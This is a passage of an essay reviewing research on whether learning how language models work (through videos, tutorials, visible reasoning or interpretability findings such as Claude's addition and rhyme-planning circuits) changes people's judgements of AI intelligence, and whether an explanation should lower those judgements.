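Silva Luna and colleagues found in two experiments in Germany, with 862 and 868 participants, that people with more "AI competence" judged the AI they read about or used more favourably. In the first, participants read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. In the second, they used a chatbot to learn about brain–computer interfaces.

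However, their measure of competence combined literacy with how much people used AI and how they felt about it. People who already like AI are likely to rate an AI system highly, so we can't tell from the combined score what knowledge contributed. The tasks were different too. Explaining scientific facts is closer to fact-checking than to writing an opinion piece, so even a measure of knowledge alone might have correlated positively with approval here, as it did for half of the tasks in Study 7. The outcomes also included trust and credibility, which are closer to ratings of ability than to a preference for AI over a person.

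The kind of knowledge also matters. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people who reported a better understanding of AI ethics found uses of AI less acceptable, but their self-rated skill with AI mostly made no difference. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, calls the evidence on literacy "nuanced". It reports that people with practical experience of an AI application tend to have a better opinion of it, but that familiarity with the task being automated may reduce support. A translator, for example, can know what a bad translation leaves out without knowing much about neural networks.

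### Anthropic's staff and the public

Surveys that compare people who work in AI with the public involve much larger differences in familiarity. In September 2025, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that AI experts were far more optimistic than the American public, which was apprehensive. But people can be apprehensive about AI and still think it is capable. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 64% feared that AI would cause job losses, which makes little sense unless they thought it could do the jobs.

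For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues put mostly the same questions to Anthropic's staff and to US adults in August 2026. A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), lists 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

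The staff rated current AI about the same as the public did, and they expected much more of future systems. This is some evidence against the simple demystification claim, that working closely with AI makes people think less of its abilities. It is a weak test, though, because the staff differ from the public in more than knowledge.

People who know more about AI also use it far more. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Sacher and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. More than half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while 5% of US workers thought so about their own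 jobs. According to the Korean summary, the researchers attribute the gap to different experience of what AI can do.

The staff also chose to work at an AI company, and some of them have money at stake. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a workforce that includes both "true believers" and "IPO hopefuls" at a company that is now public and worth $1 trillion. (An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public.) Not all of the staff build models. Anthropic also employs salespeople and people who process contracts, and someone who hands most of her paperwork to AI agents may expect a great deal of them without knowing how a model computes a probability.

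## Experiments that tell or show people how language models work

When researchers randomly choose who learns about a system, the people who get the lesson should be much like those who don't. Differences in education, occupation or enthusiasm then can't easily explain what they think afterwards. Allison Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this method with 470 American adults in November 2024, and describe the results in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. The participants had little technical knowledge, but most had used ChatGPT at least a few times.

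Three groups watched a video of less than five minutes, and a fourth group watched nothing. The videos had the same narrator, similar graphics and a shared passage on how models learn from large amounts of text, but each presented language models differently:

- **Machines.** The narrator explained how a model uses probabilities to predict one word after another. In the example, it might continue "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." with "beach" or "mountains".
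- **Tools.** The narrator listed uses, such as summarising text or preparing for an interview, and gave tips on writing requests.
- **Companions.** The narrator compared talking to a model with talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you", and called models "social and intelligent beings".

All participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). A statistical analysis sorted the capacities into three groups. The cognitive group included remembering and reasoning, the emotional group included having intentions and holding beliefs, and the physiological group covered bodily capacities.

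| Average rating (1–7) | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| "Human-like" (a separate question) | 2.62 | 2.15 |

The companion video raised mind attribution by 0.36 points overall, or about 0.4 standard deviations, judging by the width of the confidence intervals. Some viewers may have repeated what they had just heard, so the researchers left out the five capacities that the video mentioned, and the difference remained. But someone who has just heard that models are intelligent beings may well infer that they have the other 35 capacities too.

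The machine video is a closer test of demystification, and it did not noticeably lower mind attribution. The group that saw no video gave an average rating of 2.44. The three groups that did not see the companion video averaged 2.40, so the machine and tool groups together must have averaged about 2.38. With just under 120 people in each group, the true effect of these two videos could range from a fall of about a quarter of a point to a slight rise.

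Ratings of emotional and physiological capacities were already close to 1, so they had little room to fall. Ratings of cognitive capacities had plenty of room, but people who had just heard that a model picks likely next words still credited it with considerable ability to know and remember things. The video may have encouraged this. To explain attention, the operation by which a network uses the context of a word, the narrator asked viewers how they would finish the sentence about summer, then said that attention in language models "works similarly". Viewers could reasonably conclude that the model does something like what they do.

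The machine video also made people like language models more. Viewers' overall feelings averaged 4.98, against 4.48 for people who saw no video, and they were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Perhaps people warm to a technology once they feel they understand it. These results don't fit Weizenbaum's description of an observer who dismisses a program as a curio once he learns how it works.

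*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), a conference poster on a study of 529 people, also reports no effect. People attributed as much mind to language models whether a news story described them in computational or human terms. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for thinking above that of infants, animals and robots, but not above that of adults. They rated its capacity for experience below that of all the others except robots. A few metaphors in a news story may be too weak to change such opinions, although a whole video about a caring friend can.

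### Answers that contradict themselves

In August 2025, Allison Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people, and again included a group that saw none. This time, participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with a reply from an invented system called Theta. Half of the replies were correct, and half of the correct and half of the incorrect replies contained a contradiction. One version of the Port Royal reply included the claims that divers could explore the city and that diving in the area was completely banned.

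The videos made no clear difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta, which was the study's measure of reliance. The rate was between 74% and 77% in every group. But contradictions reduced agreement more among people who had seen the machine video. They agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent replies and 57% of its inconsistent ones, a drop of 30 percentage points. Among all participants, the drop was 23 points, from 85% to 62%.

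The machine video seems to have made people more careful, though not necessarily more accurate. Half of the contradictory replies gave the right answer, so rejecting them more often could cause mistakes as well as prevent them. The participants were also poor at spotting Theta's errors when they had only their own knowledge to rely on. They agreed with 71% of its correct answers and 80% of its incorrect ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

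The companion video again increased mind attribution. Ratings of cognitive capacities had fallen since the first study, from 5.58 to 5.22 on the five capacities in both surveys. The researchers suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology, which would fit Tao's remark that people get used to things that once amazed them. However, the samples were not quite comparable, because the researchers screened people by their knowledge of AI in the first study and by how often they used language models in the second.

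Using Theta also seems to have lowered some people's opinion of language models. Each participant gave ratings only once, either before or after the questions. Among those who had seen the companion video, the average cognitive rating was 5.83 for people who gave it before the questions and 5.41 for people who gave it after. For the tool video, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. Watching a system contradict itself may therefore reduce mind attribution more than hearing how it predicts words. The evidence is tentative, because the difference was not clear when the researchers combined all the groups, and they had designed Theta to be wrong half the time.

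### Playing the part of the model

The machine video covered only the first stage of training. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tutorial in which people play the model through three stages. In the first two, they predict the next token and then imitate example answers, and each wrong choice adds to their penalty. In the third, they choose between two acceptable responses to earn a reward.

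The researchers assigned 141 people to the tutorial and 133 to a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them without giving a specific cause, or recommended hotels while promoting particular ones. The tutorial reduced the chatbot's odds of success by 42% (95% confidence interval: 4% to 65%). If half the control group had given in, for example, about 37% of the tutorial group would have.

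Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale after both the tutorial and the history video, with no clear difference between the groups, perhaps because both lessons discussed AI's limitations. In the hotel task, people who had taken the tutorial rated the chatbot as more ethical (5.57 against 4.88). They seem to have become harder to persuade without forming a lower opinion of AI in general.

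The tutorial also covered persuasion, gave examples of manipulation and showed how models use emotional appeals, so one can't credit all of this to learning how training works. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a two-hour school workshop with a similar mix. It explained how language models generate text and gave students practice in staying in charge of the conversation. The students later managed their use of a model better in science problems, but either part of the workshop could have helped them.

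### One answer or ten

Chatbot users normally see a single answer, so they may not realise that the same question could have produced a different one. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested whether showing this randomness would make people trust a model less and see it as less human. They recruited 19 people at their university, nearly all of them graduate students.

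Each participant considered one of four questions: who invented the light bulb, whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, how to keep a healthy work–life balance, or a logic puzzle. They saw GPT-4's answers in three ways, in varying order:

1. a single answer;
2. ten answers side by side;
3. ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour.

After each, they filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted the system and how human it seemed, including whether it seemed conscious or lifelike.

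The puzzle shows how much the answers could vary. Keira and Clarissa have brothers, and Olive has a sister. Keira is the oldest in her family, and the other two are the youngest in theirs. Only Clarissa can have an elder brother, but in one set of ten answers, eight began by naming Keira. In one of those eight, the reasoning that followed led to Clarissa, but the opening sentence was never withdrawn.

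Swoopes and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on trust or on how human the system seemed. With 19 people, however, they could expect to detect only a fairly large effect. A simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of finding a true difference of about

2.8 / √19 ≈ 0.64

standard deviations, and would usually miss a smaller one. Many of the participants also studied computer science, and as a group they were not much inclined to see human qualities in objects, so there may have been little for the ten answers to change.

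In interviews, people drew opposite conclusions from differences between the model's answers. One participant who saw conflicting solutions to the puzzle decided the model "has no idea what it's talking about" and called its output "word salad". Another found the variety "very lifelike". A third, who had asked for advice, said that a person who answers the same question ten times will also vary the details. When the answers agreed, some people trusted the model more, and one suspected it was drawing on a reliable database.

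The ten answers showed participants that the output varies, but not why. Participants had to explain the variation themselves, and either a process like rolling dice or a thoughtful person could produce it.

### Reasoning on display

Many chatbots show some of the working that a model writes before its answer, often called its chain of thought. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes a model seem more human. The researchers drew on earlier studies, especially in medicine, but did not run an experiment to measure how people react to a chain of thought.

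They point to the language in which models write their working. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" and labels such as "reflecting" and "evaluating" sound like a person thinking, and readers may take them as signs of understanding. The working helps the model, but it may not accurately show what led to the answer. Many users see only a summary, sometimes written by a smaller model.

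In Lack and colleagues' account, visible reasoning makes a model look like something that could exercise judgement, and people defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do. They do not claim that seeing a mind in a machine is enough by itself, noting that people have minds too, but one would not ask most of them to calculate the dose of a drug. They conclude that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their answers.

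Their argument depends on a distinction between showing a process and explaining a mechanism. A television cook who describes each step of making bread shows viewers the process, but this doesn't teach them why yeast makes dough rise. Similarly, someone who reads a model's working sees intermediate results that may have affected the answer, but doesn't learn how the network computed the probability of each word in the working or the answer.

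Demystification can mean describing how a model works or showing its chain of thought, and the two could have opposite effects. The machine video described prediction and probabilities, which most people don't think of as mental, whereas a chain of thought consists of sentences that a thinking person might say. Showing people more of the process might therefore make the model seem more impressive, even though the aim is to make the process transparent.

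In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. Before the chatbot gave its suggestion, some participants saw a five-second "thinking" message about providing a safe and supportive environment, some saw one about relying on psychological studies, and some saw no message. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the suggestions in every group.

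People described the chatbot with supportive messages as warm and empathic, and the one with messages about expertise as competent and trustworthy. They found the chatbot without visible thinking less warm, and some felt it made little effort. These results support the claim that displaying a chatbot's thinking affects how much people attribute a mind to it and how they rate its ability. But the messages stated good intentions and contained no reasoning steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people judge a model when they follow its attempt at a proof.

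Actual reasoning can mislead people too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) gave 50 people GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logical problems, laid out in six ways, and inserted a single error into some of them. Participants preferred solutions that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the error in a plain series of steps. They also reported more nonexistent errors in the formats they preferred. So people who find a model's reasoning clear may still be bad at checking it, even when they can see all the relevant steps.

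### What people come to think of themselves

Learning about AI could also change people's opinion of humans. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin investigated this in five studies with 5,111 participants, published in 2023. They began with 20 human attributes, according to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023). Ten seemed to be shared with AI, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten seemed distinctive to humans, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love.

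In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable qualities of trees. They then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes. In another experiment, telling people that AI was improving was enough to raise these ratings.

Participants who read about machines using logic still thought logic just as essential to being human, although Santoro and Monin had also expected people to lower their ratings of the shared attributes. The researchers call their finding the "AI effect", a name that more often refers to the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The change they found was milder, because participants rated love and humour as more important but did not rate logic as less important.

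The article described what AI could do, not how it worked, so the experiment did not test demystification. It is unclear whether the result still holds. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin say that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. They wonder whether people who routinely use such tools still feel threatened by them. People may also no longer see some attributes on the list as distinctively human, since many have now seen a chatbot make a passable joke.

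Language models may also change how people view human thought. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) coins the title word for the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model, and suggests two ways this belief might spread. People may notice that models and humans produce similar language and infer that they think alike. They may also pick up terms such as "training data" and "next-token prediction" and start using them to describe their own minds.

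Capraro stresses that there is no direct evidence yet of how common LLMorphism is or what effects it has. He accepts some comparisons between people and language models, since people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. But he thinks it is a mistake to treat similar language as sufficient evidence of similar thinking while ignoring bodies, feelings and responsibilities. Researchers testing for LLMorphism will therefore need to find out why people make the comparison. For example, Klowden and Tao's suspicion that some human abilities are fairly unsophisticated could be a well-founded opinion or a bias, depending on their reasons.

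Experiments on related questions suggest that machines can affect how people see one another. *AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill) found that when AI agents displayed social and emotional abilities, people saw them as having more humanlike minds and then judged other people to be less human. When the agents had abilities that are impossible for humans, people contrasted humans with them instead. *Large language models have divergent effects* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) found that seeing human qualities in language models enhanced people's perception of their own minds but made other people's minds seem less unique. Neither study shows that anyone believes people think by predicting words.

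Santoro and Monin's finding is compatible with LLMorphism. Someone might decide that love and humour are what make her human, while describing her own writing as autocomplete. Explaining how a model works could encourage LLMorphism by giving people the vocabulary for it, or discourage it by making the differences obvious. Researchers could easily test this by adding some questions about how people think to the machine video, which already prompts viewers to compare the model's method with their own.

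### Which judgements moved

The table below sorts the results by the five judgements that people often combine when they speak of thinking less of a machine. Few researchers measured exactly these judgements, so the table uses reliance and persuasion as proxies for willingness to use a system, and trust or perceived competence as proxies for rated ability. A dash means the study had no comparable measure. The table omits Santoro and Monin because they asked about human beings.

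| Study and comparison | Awe | Willingness to use | Rated ability | Mind attribution | "Intelligent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allison Chen and colleagues: machine video or none | – | Same overall, lower for contradictory answers | No clear change | No clear change | Part of mind attribution |
| Allison Chen and colleagues: companion video or none | – | No clear change | No clear change | Higher | Part of mind attribution |
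| Stone: computational or human terms | – | – | – | No effect | – |
| Fan and colleagues: training tutorial or history video | – | Less easily persuaded | No clear difference | – | – |
| Swoopes and colleagues: ten answers or one | – | – | No clear change | No clear change | – |
| Cox and colleagues: visible thinking or none | – | – | Higher with talk of expertise | Higher with talk of support | – |
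| Lim and colleagues: six formats for reasoning | – | – | Trust depended on format | – | – |

None of the explanations clearly lowered people's ratings of a model's ability or how much of a mind they attributed to it, but they sometimes changed how people used its answers. The table has no results for awe, although awe is what people lose when someone explains a magic trick. The evidence linking knowledge to less awe still comes from comparing people who already differ in AI literacy.

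Researchers have studied judgements of intelligence almost as little. Allison Chen and colleagues included "having intelligence" among the capacities, but they analysed it together with the others. Averaging them can hide a change in how intelligent people think the models are, because people can judge intelligence separately from other mental qualities. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), for instance, distinguishes intelligence from the capacity for experience, such as having emotions.

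The missing experiment would first show all participants the same impressive performance, such as a model's solution to a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would then learn how the model produced it, including the training by reward, the written working and the use of a proof checker. The rest would spend the same time on an equally interesting lesson about something else. Researchers would check that people had understood the explanation, and would measure all five judgements before the lessons, straight after them and some weeks later.

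Two more groups would help to interpret a fall in the ratings. One would see an equally impressive performance and then learn that the program had looked up the answer. The other would see a person's solution and then learn how the person had found it, including the dead ends and the techniques borrowed from others. If ratings fell only for the lookup program, people would be responding to what they had learned about the method. If ratings fell equally for the lookup program, the language model and the person, people would be responding to the loss of mystery.

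## Whether anyone has yet explained how language models do it

Tao's comparison of AI tools to magic tricks assumes that someone can explain the trick, but for language models most of the explanation is still missing. The host of an interview with Tao, which *Terence Tao Explains The Math Behind AI* (2026) links to, titled it "Nobody Understands Why AI Actually Works". That overstates things, because people understand some of what they call "how a language model works". The phrase covers three things:

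- The training objective is what training rewards, which is predicting the next token and, later, producing attempts that score well.
- The architecture is the layout of the network. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, some layers move information from one token to another, and others process the information at each token.
- The learned procedure is the series of steps by which the trained network gets from a particular input to its answer.

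As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Engineers can explain the objective and the architecture because they chose both. But nobody wrote the procedure the model learned, and nothing in training made it easy to read.

"It predicts the next word" describes the task a language model is trained on, but not the procedure it learns for doing that task. Similarly, knowing that a school rewards correct exam answers doesn't tell anyone whether a pupil worked out an answer, remembered it or guessed. ELIZA was different because Weizenbaum wrote its procedure himself, so his script explained every reply.

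### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reconstruct learned procedures from the activity inside a network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many features stand for something a person can name, such as Texas or a particular rhyme.

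The researchers traced which features affect which to form a hypothesis about the model's steps, then tested it by changing the features in the original model. For example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and features for Texas were active as it did so. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model was not just repeating a memorised sentence, although the researchers found that it also used a more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

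When the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any working, it uses two paths at once:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate what amounts to an entry in a memorised table, which gives a sum ending in 5.
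3. Later features combine the results. Of the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

The estimate only needs to be less than 5 away from the right answer, because the last digit then determines the exact sum. This method also saves memory, since a table of every sum of two numbers below 100 would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries, while a table of last digits needs only 10 × 10 = 100.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. They traced the model's activity in this conversation too, and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training data, and learned separately how to add.

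Asking a model how it works is therefore not a reliable way to find out. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers altered the internal activity of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Across 78,000 measurements, no model did better than chance, although a simple statistical classifier could detect the change from the same activity with 75% to 95.8% accuracy. After extra training, one model learned to report such changes almost perfectly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on models' access to their own inner states mixed. In one study it reviews, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour.

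Claude adds by combining a rough guess with a small memorised table, and it can't report that it does this. A defender of Tao's view could call the method ad hoc, since the two parts just happen to give the right answer together. However, the model uses the same features where nobody has asked for a sum, which we wouldn't expect of a trick for answering arithmetic questions. In one academic reference, it had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active, and when the researchers swapped it for one that adds 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The same feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6.

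Someone who thinks that explaining a mechanism doesn't remove intelligence could say that the explanation shows the model working out the answer, since each path supplies part of it. Most people have also memorised the one-digit sums, and nobody thinks less of their arithmetic for it. On the Copernican view, the school method of adding column by column from the right is no more correct than the model's method of working on the size and the last digit at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues seem to take a similar view when they write that AI resembles human intelligence in some respects and is "entirely alien" in others.

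The example fits all three views, so it doesn't settle which is right. It would help to know how often models have a widely applicable method and how often they have a shortcut that breaks down.

### Planned rhymes and missed carries

Some findings suggest that models do more than you would expect from their one-token-at-a-time output. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it had written the first word of the new line, although the researchers had expected it to improvise until it needed a rhyme. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found planned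 words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in three families of open models. They copied the internal activity at the line break from a poem with one rhyme into a poem with another, and checked whether the rhyme changed. In Gemma-3-27B it changed up to 63% of the time (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%). In Qwen3-32B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B it hardly ever did. Yet in all three models, a simple classifier could often predict the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Qwen and Llama didn't use this information at that point and kept relying on the last word of the first line. So a well-rhymed couplet doesn't by itself show that a model planned it the way Claude did.

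Other findings suggest that models use shallow shortcuts. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) examines small models that write the answer to a sum one digit at a time from the left. This is awkward because carries come from the right. In 147 + 255 = 402, the 4 depends on 7 + 5 producing a carry, which raises the middle column from 9 to 10 and so produces another. The paper proposes that the models look only one column ahead. This works unless the digits in that column add up to 9, as 4 and 5 do here, in which case the model has to guess.

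They calculated that a model using this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, very close to the 97.12% that Gemma-7B achieved. Mistral-7B achieved 94.60%. However, their calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally common. In fact 10 of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so with random digits the rule should succeed

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%

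of the time. Mistral's result fits this figure well, while Gemma did better than the rule allows. The pattern of mistakes is stronger evidence. Both models did well on sums where looking one column ahead was enough, and they struggled with sums such as 246 + 155, where it was not.

Larger models also make mistakes with carries. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits each. The models generally did worse as the numbers got longer. In most mistakes, the model either misaligned the two numbers or got a carry wrong in a column that added up to 9 or 10. These two errors accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

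The carrying mistakes looked largely like independent chance errors. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability *p*, it will get *n* of them all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About 19% of columns are borderline when the digits are random, so a 100-digit sum has about 19. A model that got 2% of borderline columns wrong would get all 19 right about 68% of the time (0.98¹⁹ ≈ 0.68). Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually used a short program to do the addition.

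These results are compatible, since a model can plan a rhyme and still fail to carry a digit when adding. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) finds no consensus on whether models reason abstractly or rely on memory and rules of thumb, and suggests they probably do both.

### How much has an explanation

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published some of these successes, but thought even those captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

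By November 2026 the methods had improved, but Barez and colleagues concluded that these methods still explain only a fraction of model behaviour. There is no agreed way to measure that fraction. Model size is a serious obstacle, because training the kind of substitute network that Lindsey and colleagues used can take thousands of hours of processor time for a model with 9 billion parameters, and the leading models are far larger. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reports that tracing every step of a long piece of written reasoning still takes a great deal of computation.

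An explanation can also pass careful tests and later turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks that had learned operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. One team worked out an explanation in 2023, a second team replaced it with another in 2024, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes how language models do even addition as still under debate. It proposes that models represent the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it to a whole number, sometimes wrongly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* questions whether models rely on the mechanisms found so far, given how much trouble models have with carries.

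### When an explanation should lower the estimate

Someone who calls a system intelligent after watching it solve problems usually expects it to solve others too. An explanation gives them a reason to expect less if it meets two conditions:

1. It identifies what produced the behaviour.
2. It predicts failures that the behaviour alone did not suggest.

An explanation that doesn't meet the first condition could be true of both good and bad systems, as "it predicts the next word" is. If it meets only the first, people learn how the system succeeds but have no reason to expect it to succeed less often than they had thought.

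Anyone who agrees with Block may reject the second condition, because his table of conversations answers sensibly for the whole hour and still seems unintelligent. The explanation does predict that the machine will have nothing to say when the hour is up, but that is hardly why people change their minds about it. The two conditions suit people who think of intelligence as an ability that carries over to new problems, while identifying the method may be enough for someone who thinks the method matters in itself.

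Gilestro's position is close to the two conditions. He lists dismissing a performance because of the process behind it as a warning sign of the mimicry trap, but he accepts that a particular objection of this kind can be valid. There is much more reason to count an objection as valid if it predicts new failures.

The explanation of ELIZA meets both conditions. The script produced the replies, and a reader can use it to predict mistakes they wouldn't expect from the published conversation. Its template for "unhappy" allows any words between "are" and "unhappy", so a user who types "I am never unhappy" should get the reply "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE UNHAPPY". A reader who was impressed by the program's sympathy has good reason to be less impressed after learning this.

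A conventional chess engine tries out moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move with the best score against the strongest defence. This explains how it plays, and predicts that an engine which always stops at the same depth will miss a disaster one move later. Engines now search some lines more deeply to avoid this. For a strong engine, the explanation predicts few failures at chess, so it gives no reason to think less of how the engine plays. But it does predict that the engine can't do anything else, so someone who had assumed that such a good player must be clever in general should change their mind.

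Whether anyone has explained how a current language model does a task depends on the task. Researchers have a partial explanation of how some models add, and studies of their errors show where they go wrong. A model that can prove theorems may still fail to add two long numbers, which someone who had only seen its proofs would not expect. That failure is a reason to think less of its unaided arithmetic, but not of its proofs. No explanation of the long reasoning behind a difficult proof yet comes close to meeting the first condition. "It predicts the next word" doesn't meet it either, and some of the failures that people inferred from that phrase, such as an inability to plan ahead, have turned out not to be general.

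*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of a fixed width. The model receives no information about how long a line looks on the page, so it has to count characters. It represents the count as a position along a curve in a six-dimensional space, compares this with the width of the earlier lines, and works out whether the next word will fit. When the researchers changed this position, the model broke lines in different places.

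They also noticed that the parts of the network that normally look back to the previous line break sometimes looked at the characters "@@" instead, which mark a position in records of changes to computer code. So they put "@@" into ordinary prose, and the model lost track of where the line should end. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. This explanation meets both conditions, since nobody would have guessed the failure from watching the model break lines correctly. Yet it should barely lower anyone's opinion of the model, because the failure is narrow and people also misjudge the length of a line when someone draws arrowheads on its ends.

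An explanation can also raise someone's estimate of a model's intelligence. Someone who thought that a model made up its poems word by word would have reason to judge Claude more intelligent after learning that it had chosen "rabbit" in advance.

### Weber's tram passenger

People can lose their sense of mystery about something without learning how it works. The sociologist Max Weber made this point in his 1917 lecture "Science as a Vocation". As Ethika Politika (2017) quotes him, the growing role of science and calculation does not mean that people know more about the conditions in which they live. But they believe that "if one but wished one could learn it at any time" (*The Disenchantment of Modern Life*, 2006), that no mysterious forces are at work, and that calculation can in principle master everything. Weber called this the disenchantment of the world. His example was a tram passenger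 who is content to rely on the tram without knowing what makes it move.

A short lesson on next-word prediction might disenchant people because they learn what the model is trained to do, assume that the engineers know the rest, and stop wondering how it works.

Nothing mysterious happens when a language model runs. A developer can inspect every parameter and every intermediate number, and a computer can repeat the simple arithmetic exactly. But this doesn't mean that people can learn how a model produced a particular answer whenever they like. A tram passenger can ask an engineer how the tram works, but often nobody can explain how a model found the key idea in a proof. A complete list of the numbers would help about as much as a list of every neuron that fired in a mathematician's head.

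Most of what language models do has not yet been explained, but it is reasonable to hope that researchers will find out how the models do it, perhaps with the help of AI. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had AI agents explain the parts of 84 small, partly artificial networks by forming hypotheses and testing them. They found the agents promising, but the main difficulty was still checking the explanations reliably. Barez and colleagues warn that translating a network's activity into steps a person can follow may always leave something out.

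## What happened to the standard when machines mastered chess, conversation and mathematics

People sometimes think less of a machine's achievement even though nobody has explained how the machine did it. Once a machine can do a task, they tend to stop counting the task as a sign of intelligence, which is known as the AI effect. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler said that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Pamela McCorduck gave the researchers' side in her history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979), writing that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good draughts, a chorus of critics replied that it wasn't thinking.

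Taken literally, Tesler's sentence means that no machine could ever be intelligent, because each task a machine mastered would stop counting as a sign of intelligence. Klowden and Tao's warning about a "god of the gaps" applies to this reasoning. This version of the AI effect is also stronger than the one Santoro and Monin found in their experiments.

But people are sometimes right to take a task off the list. Multiplying large numbers in one's head used to look like a sign of brilliance. When cheap calculators could do it, hardly anyone concluded that calculators were intelligent, because a simple procedure had turned out to be enough. Three questions help to tell whether people have corrected a standard or merely moved it:

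1. Did anyone state the new criterion before the machine succeeded? If nobody thought of it until the machine had met the old one, people may have chosen it to keep the machine out.
2. Do people apply it to one another? If a machine has to invent a new theory to count as intelligent, most people don't count either.
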